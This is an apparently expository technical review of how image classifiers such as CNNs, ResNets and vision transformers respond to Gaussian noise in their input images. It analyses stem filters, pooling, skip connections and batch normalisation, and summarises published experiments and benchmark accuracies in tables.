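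This result applies only if the image contains the noise before it is shrunk, as it would with camera noise. If a tester resizes the image and then adds noise with the same σ, the pixels are equally noisy at both sizes, and the classifier has more of them to average in the larger image.

The theorems can explain how trained networks behave only if learned filters are low-pass. Kim and colleagues checked their assumption on box and Gaussian filters, which are low-pass by design, but not on learned ones. In *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain*, Heravi, Aghdam and Puig (2015) computed the frequency responses of seven first-layer filters in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet. These filters passed high frequencies as well as low and middle ones, so the first layer's output was still noisy.

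The stem of a vision transformer doesn't have to average either. In the common "base" size, it turns the 768 numbers of a 16 by 16 patch into 768 outputs. That map could be a rotation, which preserves all of the image and the noise. With 32 by 32 patches, the stem turns 3,072 numbers into 768 outputs, so it has to discard at least three quarters of the directions. If it keeps the directions in which photographs vary most, it removes three quarters of the noise power but little of the image. This would match the theorem's factor of four, even if few of the filters were simple averages.

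### Noise gain against signal gain

Two classic edge detectors illustrate why frequency response alone can mislead. The Prewitt and Sobel filters both subtract the left column of a 3 by 3 window from the right column. Prewitt weights the three rows equally, while Sobel weights them 1, 2, 1. Because Sobel suppresses high frequencies along the edge better, Heravi and colleagues call it more tolerant of noise. But for a straight vertical edge with a brightness step of 1, the matched filter argument favours Prewitt:

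| | Response to the edge | Noise gain | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewitt | 3 | 6 | 1.22/σ |
| Sobel | 4 | 12 | 1.15/σ |

Equal weights exactly match a straight edge, but low-pass filters also often improve the signal-to-noise ratio of photographs, whose power is mostly at low frequencies. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness*, by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, defines robust features by their signal-to-noise ratio and identifies them with low-frequency signals.

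Heravi and colleagues also measured how smoothing noisy images with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter affects how trained networks classify them. They used only images that the networks had classified correctly when clean. The filter's width parameter was 0.5 pixels, which gives it a noise gain of 0.41, equivalent to lowering σ by 36%.

On CIFAR-10, smoothing helped in strong noise about as much as the noise gain predicts. At σ = 0.157, it raised accuracy from 42.4% to 65.3%, close to the 67.8% that the same network scored on unsmoothed images at σ = 0.098. In very weak noise (σ = 0.004), smoothing lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 90.7%, presumably because it blurred details that the network relied on.

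AlexNet, tested on the larger photographs of Caltech-101, benefited much less from smoothing. At σ = 0.157, smoothing raised its accuracy from 65.2% to 73.8%, whereas lowering σ by 36% would have raised it to about 86%. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and may already average out much of the fine-grained noise that smoothing removes.

The noise gains of successive layers don't simply multiply. One 2 by 2 average has a noise gain of 0.25, but two in a row have a gain of 0.14, not the 0.06 that multiplying would give. After the first average, neighbouring pixels share some of their noise, so the second has less independent noise to cancel.

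### Pooling and attention

The third theorem of Kim and colleagues compares average and max pooling when the noise is independent at each position. The first two rows of the table give the values they computed for a uniform signal, where all the clean values in a window are equal. The third row is the mean squared error minus the squared bias. The last row assumes a different signal, with a single peak of height a, far above the noise, and zeros elsewhere.

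| | Average, 2 × 2 | Max, 2 × 2 | Average, 3 × 3 | Max, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.25σ² | 1.55σ² | 0.11σ² | 2.56σ² |
| Bias | 0 | +1.03σ | 0 | +1.49σ |
| Variance | 0.25σ² | 0.49σ² | 0.11σ² | 0.36σ² |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of a single peak | a/(2σ) | a/σ | a/(3σ) | a/σ |

Max pooling has an upward bias because the largest of several noisy values usually lies above the true value. In a 2 by 2 window, this bias accounts for about two thirds of the mean squared error. A similar shift at every position may affect later layers less than random errors would. The variance of max pooling is only about twice that of average pooling.

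Max pooling preserves a single peak in noise better than average pooling does. It passes on the peak with the noise at that position, while 2 by 2 average pooling divides the peak by four and the noise only by two. Average pooling suits a uniform patch, because its equal weights match the signal there. The ResNets that Kim and colleagues trained were more accurate in noise with average pooling, so the networks' early features may be closer to uniform patches than to single peaks.

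Pooling layers inside a network also receive noise that is correlated between positions. ResNet-50 starts with 7 by 7 filters placed two pixels apart, so neighbouring windows overlap by five sevenths. If these filters averaged their windows, 2 by 2 average pooling afterwards would reduce the noise variance by only 27%, compared with 75% for independent noise.

Attention can average noise too, since it mixes the vectors of all N patches with weights a₁, …, a_N that add up to 1. If noise didn't affect these weights, the noise gain would be Σaᵢ², which is 1/N when the weights are equal and 1 when all the weight is on one patch. A 224 by 224 image has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the gain could be as low as 1/196. But the weights depend on the noisy vectors, so noise can also shift attention to the wrong patches.

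### Skip connections

In a residual block, y = x + F(x), the skip path passes on all the noise in x. Let τ² be the variance of that noise and g the noise gain of F. If the noise in the two parts is uncorrelated, the variances add:

noise variance of y = τ²(1 + g).

Under this assumption, no block can reduce the noise variance. With g = 0.1, the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 would multiply the variance by 1.1¹⁶ = 4.6.

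But the signal can grow faster than the noise. Suppose F averages ten neighbouring values that have the same signal s as x but independent noise. F(x) then has signal s and noise variance 0.1τ², so y has signal 2s and noise variance 1.1τ². The signal-to-noise ratio is 1.9 times the input's, compared with 3.2 times without the skip path.

The noise in x and F(x) can also be correlated, since F receives the same noisy x. If F computes a local average minus x, the noise on the skip path cancels and y is the local average. A residual network can therefore average out noise as well as a plain network can, but F has to learn to subtract the noise, and clean training images contain no noise to learn from.

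Some blocks also shrink the feature map, so their skip path has to shrink it too. ResNet-D and ResNet-T do this with average pooling, while ResNet-C and ResNet-S keep only one position in four. For independent noise, averaging cuts the variance on the skip path to a quarter, and dropping positions leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues found ResNet-D more accurate in noise than ResNet-C, which has the same stem, on all five of their datasets.

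### ReLU and batch normalisation

A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so zero-mean noise in its input raises its average output. If a unit's input is 0 on the clean image and the noise reaching it has standard deviation τ, the output has a mean of 0.40τ and a variance of 0.34τ². The shift in the mean is the same as for a clipped black pixel. The shift is negligible when the clean input is far from zero on either side, so it mostly affects units near their threshold.

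Averaging 100 such units with independent noise reduces the standard deviation of the random part to 0.058τ but leaves the shift at 0.40τ. A later unit that mixes positive and negative weights can cancel much of the shift.

Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks*, derive the corresponding rule for noise inside a network. Independent noise produces an output variance proportional to the sum of the squared weights, while noise shared by a whole layer produces a variance proportional to the square of the summed weights. They trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST to test accuracies of 92.3% and 92.1%, but the same shared noise gave output variances that differed by orders of magnitude. Training on clean images doesn't seem to control how much shared noise reaches the output.

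Batch normalisation can make such shifts worse. In its basic form, it replaces a feature h with

γ(h − m)/√v + β,

where γ and β are learned, and m and v are the feature's stored training mean and variance. Noise shifts the feature's mean by some amount δ and adds τ² to its variance. The layer still subtracts m and divides by √v, so before scaling by γ, the result has mean δ/√v instead of 0 and variance 1 + τ²/v instead of 1. The next layers then receive inputs unlike those in training.

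The best direct evidence for this mechanism comes from adversarial images. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, found that such images shift the inputs of batch normalisation layers. When they replaced the stored averages with averages from the test batch, networks with batch normalisation were no longer more vulnerable than networks without it. Gaussian noise also shifts the inputs, so recomputing the averages should help there too, but it can't remove the noise itself, because subtracting a constant and rescaling leaves each feature's signal-to-noise ratio unchanged.

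Batch normalisation can also amplify weak, noisy features. Suppose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95. One filter computes the sum of two neighbours divided by √2, and another computes their difference divided by √2. Both have a noise gain of 1. On clean images, the sum has a variance of 0.122 and the difference only 0.003. Normalisation scales both to a clean variance of 1. At σ = 0.1, the noise variance is then 0.08 in the sum but 3.2 in the difference. Later layers receive far more noise than they would without normalisation, unless γ or their own weights scale the difference down.

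Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained networks with and without batch normalisation. The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 and their average accuracies under Gaussian noise across the five severities of CIFAR-10-C. The WideResNet, a residual network with wider layers, used a special initialisation to reduce its reliance on batch normalisation.

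| | Clean, without | Clean, with | In noise, without | In noise, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with 8 layers | 87.9% | 88.7% | 65.6% | 56.4% |
| VGG with 13 layers | 91.7% | 93.0% | 64.5% | 43.6% |
| WideResNet | 94.6% (reduced) | 95.9% | 63.3% (reduced) | 51.2% |

In all three, batch normalisation slightly improved accuracy on clean images but considerably lowered it on noisy ones. These results don't show whether the drop came from stored averages, amplified features, or other differences in what the networks learned.

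Batch normalisation doesn't always make networks less robust to noise. Galloway and colleagues tested pretrained ImageNet networks in noise with σ ≈ 0.11 and counted how often the correct label was among a network's five most likely ones. This share was higher with batch normalisation for VGG-16 (65.4% against 60.7% without it) and VGG-19 (68.8% against 64.9%), and differed by less than a percentage point for VGG-11 and VGG-13.

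### Whether noise fades or grows with depth

Sigmoid units can limit how much noise grows through a deep network. In a network with three hidden layers, Maksimov and colleagues report average noise gains of 45, 13, 17 and 24 for the successive weight matrices. If all units were linear and the noise stayed independent, its variance would grow about 240,000-fold. But the hidden units are sigmoids, whose slope is at most ¼, so each hidden layer reduces the variance of small noise at least 16-fold. Together, the three layers limit the growth to at most 59-fold, and the signal also grows.

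Several studies of this question concern analogue hardware, where each unit adds its own noise. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019) reports that it took about 20 layers for the signal-to-noise ratio to fall to half that of a network with one hidden layer. According to *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (2021), noise generally accumulates only up to a limit, and activation functions with a slope below one can suppress the accumulation entirely. Pixel noise enters only once, so it should build up less in the same networks.

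However, noise may do more damage when it enters at the first layer. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) added noise to the output of one layer at a time, during both training and testing, and measured how much noise brought accuracy halfway down to chance. For LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, the first and last trainable layers tolerated less noise than those between them. Maksimov and colleagues also found that noise reduced accuracy more when it entered an earlier hidden layer.

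Remedies for hardware noise don't necessarily work for noisy images. *Impact of white noise in artificial neural networks trained for classification* (Semenova and Brunner, 2024) replaced each hidden unit of an MNIST network with several copies and averaged their outputs. With ten copies, the network stayed accurate even when the noise in each unit had a standard deviation of 0.5. But if the noise is in the image, all ten copies receive the same noise, and averaging their outputs doesn't reduce it. Extra units can average out pixel noise only if they each combine the pixels differently.

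Arora and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise vector was 10% as long as that layer's input vector. The relative error it caused shrank rapidly through the later layers. For pixels, 10% corresponds to σ ≈ 0.025 if the input was normalised and σ ≈ 0.05 if it wasn't, so the noise was fairly mild.

This fading depends on training, not just depth. Arora and colleagues found that individual layers in the trained VGG-19 were much less sensitive to noise, relative to their signal, than those in a randomly initialised one, especially the higher layers. They also trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels, so there was no general pattern to learn. The layer they plotted was more sensitive to noise than the same layer in an AlexNet trained on the true labels. Layers thus seem to match their inputs more closely when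 the training data contain real regularities, even though the training images have no added noise.

Less relative error doesn't guarantee better accuracy, because a small error can still change the predicted class. Galloway and colleagues found that, without batch normalisation, fully connected networks on MNIST became more robust as they got deeper, but VGG networks on CIFAR-10 became less robust. The VGG networks' accuracy in noise with σ ≈ 0.12 was 81.7% with 8 layers, 81.5% with 11 and 77.8% with 13, while their clean accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.7%.

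## Experiments that train networks and then test them in noise

Changing one layer to lower its noise gain can also alter what the rest of the network learns, so only an experiment can show how the change affects accuracy. Ready-made networks usually differ in training data and training recipe as well as architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of one design change. Researchers who train their own networks can keep the data and recipe fixed and change one part of the design. All the networks in this section were trained on images without added noise.

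### A fully connected network on MNIST

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, trained a fully connected network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 ReLU units on MNIST. They tested it on 1,000 digits while raising σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It was 97.9% accurate on clean digits.

They multiply σ by each pixel's own standard deviation instead of using the usual 0–1 scale. Pixels that are black in every image therefore get no noise, and many others near the edge get almost none. As a result, the test omits the harm that white noise can do through those pixels' weights, which are largely untrained. A value between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so their σ = 1 means at most 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, and less for most pixels.

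Instead of accuracy in noise, they report the Brier score, which also depends on the network's confidence:

score = ½ Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)², averaged over the images.

Here pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A fully confident answer scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Spreading the probability evenly over ten digits scores 0.45. At each σ, Levene and Harris drew the noise repeatedly, took the 95th percentile of the scores, and divided it by the clean score of 0.0137.

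The resulting curve closely fits a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))),

with a = 31.3, b = 4.54, c = 0.399 and d = 0.56. It is steepest at σ = c. Its knee, the point of greatest curvature before that, is at σ = 0.187, where the score is 2.8 times its clean value.

At the knee, the MNIST network's score is 2.8 times its clean score but still only 0.038. Each misclassified digit scores at least 0.25, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so at most about 15% of the digits can be wrong. If errors grow in proportion to the score, about 6% are wrong. Dividing by the clean score also makes accurate networks look fragile. A heart-disease classifier in the same study started at 0.106, and its score had not quite doubled by σ = 1, while the MNIST network's had risen 29-fold to about 0.40.

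Levene and Harris also added noise to only a random share of the pixels. The score doubled at σ = 0.153 with noise on every pixel and at σ = 0.465 with noise on a quarter of them. For a linear classifier, only the total noise variance along w matters, so σ should have to be twice as large to have the same effect when only a quarter of the pixels are noisy. For this network it had to be about three times as large, so the linear formula only roughly describes it.

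### A small convolutional network on two datasets

In *Convolutional neural networks with extra-classical receptive fields*, Hu and Mihalas (2018) trained the same small network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The network has two convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling, and then two fully connected layers. They also trained a version with weight decay and dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. The table gives average accuracies over ten training runs.

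| | Clean | σ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 91.6% | 81.0% |
| MNIST, weight decay and dropout | 97.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 96.2% | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6% | 51.5% | 36.6% | 26.0% | 20.6% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay and dropout | 43.1% | 42.5% | 40.4% | 36.9% | 32.6% | 28.9% |

At σ = 0.2, the network retains over 99% of its clean accuracy on MNIST but only 61% on CIFAR-10, so a design's noise tolerance on one dataset is a poor predictor of its tolerance on the other.

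The training recipe also affects robustness to noise. On CIFAR-10, weight decay and dropout lower clean accuracy by 16.5 points, but the regularised network is more accurate from σ = 0.2 upwards. The two accuracy curves cross above σ = 0.1, the highest level in CIFAR-10-C, so a test on that benchmark would favour the unregularised network at every noise level. Someone who didn't know how the two networks were trained could easily attribute the difference to architecture.

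The convolutional network seems to tolerate more noise than the fully connected network, though the comparison is rough. At σ = 0.5, the unregularised convolutional network got 19% of the digits wrong. The fully connected network's score of 0.40 would mean 40% errors if it was fully confident in every answer, and the noise added to its images was no stronger at any pixel. But weight decay and dropout alone cut the convolutional network's errors from 19% to 8%, so differences in training could explain much of the gap.

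Hu and Mihalas ran one test in which the recipe can't be the explanation. After training, they froze the weights and added connections between nearby units in the same convolutional layer. With these connections, a unit's output f becomes

f × (1 + α Σ W f′),

where f′ is the output of a neighbouring unit and α sets the overall strength. W is positive if the two units are active together more often than chance would predict on the clean training images, and negative if less often. Each unit thus combines its own evidence with its neighbours', which partly averages out their noise.

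On MNIST at σ = 0.5, the connections raised accuracy from 81.0% to 89.0% but lowered accuracy on clean digits by 1.6 points. They raised the regularised network's accuracy by only about one point at the same σ. On CIFAR-10, the connections improved accuracy by at most about 2.5 points, and they made almost no difference to the regularised version.

### Dense and sparse convolutional networks

In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) compared ordinary (dense) convolutional networks with sparse ones. Each layer of a sparse network keeps the outputs of its k most active units and sets the rest to zero. In the fully connected hidden layer, each unit also receives only a random 30% of the possible inputs.

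On MNIST, they set randomly chosen pixels to a constant value near white, so the noise wasn't Gaussian. They varied the share of these pixels from 0% to 50% in steps of 5 points. The table gives the share of correct answers over all eleven levels, calculated from their totals.

| | Clean | All noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, one convolutional layer | 99.1% | 67.8% |
| Dense, two convolutional layers | 99.3% | 88.2% |
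| Sparse, one convolutional layer | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| Sparse, two convolutional layers | 99.1% | 94.3% |

Sparse networks were clearly more accurate in this noise, but it isn't obvious that the advantage carries over to Gaussian noise. Near-white pixels make a mostly black digit image much brighter, but Gaussian noise has mean zero and brightens black pixels only through clipping. If added brightness raises the activity of all units equally, a sparse network still selects the same k most active units, whereas a ReLU has a fixed threshold and passes the increase on.

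The dense and sparse networks also differed in their numbers of filters and hidden units. When Ahmad and Scheinkman swapped single layers, most mixtures did better than the best dense network. However, a mixture with sparse convolutional layers and a hidden layer that combined sparse weights with ordinary outputs got only 64.2% right. When that hidden layer's weights were ordinary too, accuracy was 93.0%, so removing weights doesn't help by itself.

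They did use white noise on a different task, recognizing spoken digits. The sparse network gave 29% more correct answers over all noise levels than the better of two dense ones. This is some evidence that sparsity helps against noise that has no brightening effect. But the recordings went through a frequency analysis before reaching the network, so the noise no longer had the form it has in an image test.

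### Residual networks on CIFAR-10

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Defective Convolutional Networks*, plotted accuracy against noise level for an ordinary ResNet-18, which was 95.3% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy stayed steady up to σ = 8 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.031 on the 0–1 scale, and then dropped sharply. They used 5,000 images that every tested model classified correctly when clean, so the curve starts at 100%. They also clipped the noise at ±2σ, which lowers its standard deviation by about 4%. Even the mildest noise in CIFAR-10-C (σ = 0.04) is beyond the flat part of this curve.

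*A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks (2019)* gives exact figures for similar networks, 28-layer WideResNets. It reports the noise as a variance, which is shown in the table as σ. The wide network has ten times as many channels per layer as the narrow one.

| σ | Narrow | Wide | Wide, with push-pull layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
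| 0.022 | 87.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| 0.032 | 80.0% | 85.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.071 | 40.7% | 48.6% | 63.2% |
| 0.1 | 22.4% | 29.7% | 43.6% |
| 0.14 | 12.3% | 18.6% | 25.9% |
| 0.17 | 10.6% | 14.6% | 18.3% |

A residual network on CIFAR-10 stays near its clean accuracy only when the noise is weak, and even the wide network has lost more than 10 points by σ = 0.032. Making the network ten times wider adds 7 points at σ = 0.1. A push-pull layer takes each filter's response and subtracts the response of an enlarged copy of the filter with opposite signs. Using this layer adds almost twice as many points as the extra width and barely lowers clean accuracy.

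At σ = 0.1, Hu and Mihalas's small convolutional network was 51.5% accurate and the wide residual network was 29.7% accurate, although the small network's clean accuracy was more than 36 points lower. A residual network trained to high clean accuracy can be much worse in noise than a simple network without skip connections. The two networks also differ in depth and training recipe, so skip connections may not be the reason. The small network lacks batch normalisation too, which lowered accuracy in noise in Galloway and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

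Luo and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 in which they had permanently set the outputs of 90% of the units in the lowest blocks, chosen at random, to zero before training. Trained on the same data as the intact network, it kept high accuracy up to σ = 16 (0.063), twice the noise level at which the intact network did, and then declined more slowly. Its clean accuracy was 87.7%.

They attribute the gain to a weaker reliance on texture. A filter in the next layer can compare two neighbouring responses only if both units still work, which makes fine local patterns hard to detect. Other tests fit this explanation. One cut ImageNet photographs into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys shapes but preserves texture. A damaged ResNet-18 scored 56.9% on these images and an intact one 84.4%. The damaged network did better than the intact one on pictures with their textures painted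 over, scoring 20.2% against 15.3%.

### ResNet-50 with one part changed at a time

Kim and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on five datasets: pets, the mixed objects of Caltech-101, aircraft, birds and cars. Each dataset has only 7,000 to 16,000 images, and they used 70% of them for training. At test time they drew σ at random between 0.1 and 0.22. All figures below are averages of five training runs.

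They first varied the width of the stem's filters and the size of the images, which ranged up to 896 pixels a side. Wider filters and smaller images both improved accuracy in noise, and the error rate tended to fall with the square of the change. The direction of these effects agrees with their theorems on noise gain, but those theorems concern the variance of the noise, and the error rate needn't fall in proportion to that variance.

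The result for image size is a little surprising if the noise was added after resizing, because a larger image gives the classifier more pixels to average. The trained networks evidently didn't learn to average out the noise, which makes sense because their training images contained none.

#### Pooling in the stem

A standard ResNet-50 has a max pooling layer in its stem. Kim and colleagues replaced it with either average pooling or nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps the value at one fixed position in each window. The table gives test accuracy in noise.

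| | Max | Nearest-neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Caltech-101 | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling came first on all five datasets, though its lead on birds was smaller than the spread between training runs. It also came first on all five using ResNet-50-D and using ResNet-101-D, which has about twice as many layers.

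Average pooling improved ResNet-50-D's accuracy in noise without a similar gain on clean images, so higher clean accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. On aircraft, pooling raised accuracy from 31.5% to 44.8% in noise and from 68.8% to 69.6% on clean images. On birds, accuracy rose 5 points in noise and fell 1.4 points on clean images.

Max pooling beat nearest-neighbour pooling in 11 of the 15 comparisons, even though it has a higher mean squared error for a uniform signal. Its variance is lower, and the networks' accuracy follows variance more closely than it follows mean squared error, perhaps because later layers can cancel much of max pooling's constant bias.

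Adding average pooling to the later downsampling layers brought little further benefit. On aircraft, a ResNet-50 scored 42.3% with average pooling throughout and 43.1% with it only in the stem. This fits the fact that pooling cancels less noise once earlier filters have made the noise correlated.

#### The C, D, S and T variants

Of the four ResNet-50 variants, D and T shrink the feature map by average pooling, while C and S do it by skipping positions. C, D and T have similar stems, made of three layers of 3 by 3 filters. The stem of S has the same layout but twice as many channels as C's.

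| Test accuracy in noise | T | D | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 38.1% | 36.1% | 34.0% | 22.9% |
| Caltech-101 | 59.7% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 49.5% |
| Aircraft | 29.9% | 30.4% | 26.1% | 5.5% |
| Birds | 26.3% | 27.7% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Cars | 55.0% | 53.2% | 40.5% | 28.5% |

Kim and colleagues call pooling the core difference between the variants. Comparing D with C is the cleanest test of this because both have the same stem. The gap between them is 12.7 points on cars, far more than the spread between runs, but only 1.3 to 4.3 points on the other datasets.

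The gap between C and S is larger on every dataset except cars, where it is 12.0 points. Pooling can't explain this gap because both variants skip positions. The wider stem is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison gives only accuracies in noise, so S may have trained badly on these small datasets and been worse on clean images too.

The original ResNet-50, with max pooling, differs from C only in its stem, which has a single layer of 7 by 7 filters. On four of the datasets, the two score within 2 points of each other in noise. Three stacked layers of narrow filters therefore seem to do only slightly worse, if at all, than one layer of wide filters, presumably because together they cover at least as large a window.

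The original leads by 7.8 points on pets, but that figure is unreliable. The standard deviation between runs of C on pets is 10.4 points, so the average of five runs is uncertain by about 5 points. The five runs of ResNet-50-D in the comparison of variants, for example, averaged 36.1% on noisy pets, while what appears to be the same network averaged 47.8% in the pooling experiment. Differences of a few points between architectures are therefore weak evidence, particularly when they come from single training runs.

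### Separating skip connections from depth and normalisation

None of these experiments trains a fully connected, a plain convolutional and a residual network with one recipe and tests all three in white Gaussian noise. *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise* (2020) has part of this design. It applies the same training rules to a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 3,136 units and to ResNet-50, using MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. Training stops once a network reaches 99.0% accuracy on validation images, which removes differences in clean accuracy, but the fully connected network was the one exception to this rule. The study is also about adversarial noise.

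The results of Galloway and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C allow a partial comparison of plain and residual convolutional networks. With batch normalisation, their WideResNet was 7.6 points more accurate in noise than their 13-layer VGG, a plain network, but without it the VGG was 1.2 points more accurate. The residual network's advantage therefore depended on normalisation, and removing normalisation changed both networks' scores by more than the difference between the architectures. Changing one pooling layer had a similarly large effect in Kim and colleagues' experiments on aircraft.

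This evidence doesn't support a general ranking of plain and residual networks. A fully connected network on MNIST probably tolerates less noise than a small convolutional one, but even that comparison draws on experiments with different training recipes and different noise.

#### What a skip connection changes

In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, Yu and Tomasi (2019) removed batch normalisation and let each skip connection bypass a single convolution, to isolate the skip connection. A residual block then computes ReLU(x + Ax), where A is the convolution, and a plain block computes ReLU(Ax).

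Adding x is the same as adding 1 to the weight that links each channel to itself at the centre of the filter. Every simplified residual network is therefore a plain network with different weights. If a plain network starts with 1 added to each of those weights, and its weight decay targets are shifted in the same way, the two networks compute the same function throughout training.

In these networks, then, a skip connection doesn't let the network compute anything new. It can affect robustness only by changing where training starts and hence where it ends. In the experiments, the weights moved only a little during training, so the starting point has a lasting influence.

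Differences in clean accuracy matter most when comparing deep networks. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the simplified plain network had an error rate of 12.6% with 20 layers and 22.1% with 44, while the residual version had 11.3% and 11.8%. A comparison in noise between the two 44-layer networks would therefore start with a gap of about 10 points in clean accuracy. Between shallower networks, the skip connections might make little difference.

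Yu and Tomasi conclude that residual networks are more stable against noise, but they mean noise in the weights. They measured the ratio

μ = ‖Ax‖ / (‖A‖‖x‖),

which is high when a layer responds strongly to its input for the size of its weights. This is closely related to the factor of Arora and colleagues for how much a layer worsens the ratio of noise power to signal power, which equals 1/(nμ²) for n inputs. The ratio was higher in residual networks for all but two layers.

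For residual networks, however, the measure leaves the 1s added for the skip path out of ‖A‖ but keeps their effect in the response. That is reasonable for noise in the learned weights, because the 1s are fixed, but not for noise in the image, which also travels along the skip path. If all the learned weights of a layer were zero, the layer would pass on a noisy image's positive values unchanged, yet it would be infinitely stable by this measure.

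#### Changing the rest of the residual block

*Robust learning with implicit residual networks (2019)* keeps the skip connection and changes how the block uses F. An ordinary block outputs y = x + F(x). An implicit block solves

y = x + (1 − θ)F(x) + θF(y)

for y, so θ = 0 gives the ordinary block and θ = 1 evaluates F entirely at the block's own output. The idea comes from numerical methods for differential equations, which treat each block as a small step in time.

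A simple case shows why this might limit noise. If F(x) = −λx with λ > 0, the ordinary block multiplies any disturbance by 1 − λ, which makes it larger when λ exceeds 2. The fully implicit block multiplies it by 1/(1 + λ), which always makes it smaller. The signal shrinks by the same factor in this example, so any benefit must come from F acting differently on signal and noise.

The experiment used networks based on ResNet-18 and 1,000 MNIST digits. All versions labelled every clean digit correctly. At a noise level of 0.2, accuracy was 89.2% for θ = 0, 96.3% for θ = 0.5 and 98.4% for θ = 1. Since every version has skip connections, the 9-point difference between θ = 0 and θ = 1 must come from the rest of the block. However, the test images were apparently noisy copies of the training digits, and a network may have larger margins on digits it was trained on than on new ones.

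#### Depth and normalisation

Greater depth helped somewhat in the residual networks of Kim and colleagues. ResNet-101-D was 1.1 to 7.6 points more accurate in noise than ResNet-50-D across all five datasets and all three kinds of stem pooling. Its accuracy on clean images was often slightly lower, so the gain doesn't come only from better classification overall. In the plain VGG networks of Galloway and colleagues, accuracy in noise fell as depth increased from 8 to 13 layers. Skip connections may make extra depth useful in noise, but the two studies used different images and different depths, and only the residual networks in this comparison had batch normalisation.

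Normalisation can also help. Kim and colleagues trained two vision transformers on ImageNet that differed only in one extra normalisation layer, placed between the patch stem and the first attention block. On clean images, top-five accuracy was 93.8% without the layer and 94.1% with it. In noise with σ between 0.2 and 0.44, it was 69.0% without the layer and 76.1% with it.

When noise makes a patch's vector longer, this normalisation layer shrinks it back to the usual size, so the attention blocks receive inputs on the scale they were trained on. Unlike batch normalisation, it doesn't rely on stored averages.

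## Surveys of pretrained models, from AlexNet to vision transformers

Testing a pretrained ImageNet classifier on noisy images requires no training, so surveys can cover far more networks than training experiments can, and can use larger and more varied photographs.

### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Dodge and Karam tested four pretrained convolutional networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, and raised σ from 0.04 to 0.39 in ten steps (10 to 100 on the 0–255 scale). Two of the networks had AlexNet's layout, and the other two, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, were much deeper. All four were sensitive to noise, but the two deeper networks lost accuracy more slowly. At σ = 0.35, the average accuracy of the four was below 20%.

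Dodge and Karam suggest that depth gives a network more room to learn features that noise doesn't affect. The number of weights can't explain the differences in robustness, because GoogLeNet has 7 million and VGG-16 has 138 million, with the two AlexNet-type networks in between. Wide stem filters can't explain them either, because AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and VGG-16's are 3. AlexNet would be the more robust of the two, according to the theorems on stem filters, if its filters were low-pass.

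*DeepCorrect* (Borkar and Karam, 2017) compared AlexNet with ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. On clean images, AlexNet's accuracy was 56.9% and ResNet-18's was 69.1%. Averaged over six noise levels from σ = 0.04 to 0.39, their accuracies fell to 23.8% and 32.6%. ResNet-18 thus kept a larger share of its clean accuracy (47% against 42%) but lost more percentage points (36.6 against 33.2).

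The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether these averages include the clean images. If they do, the averages over noisy images alone are about 18% and 26%, and ResNet-18 still retains more accuracy under noise but also drops further from its clean accuracy.

The damage carries over to other tasks. Borkar and Karam trained linear classifiers for Caltech-101 on fixed features from an AlexNet layer. Accuracy was 85.0% on clean images but averaged 34.2% on noisy ones, even though the training data included noisy images. Much of the useful information must therefore have been missing from the features, or at least inaccessible to a linear classifier.

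ImageNet-C extended the comparison to more networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich give these scores for Gaussian noise, where 100% means as many errors as AlexNet:

| | Clean error | Corruption Error in Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 107% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 97% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 87% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89% |
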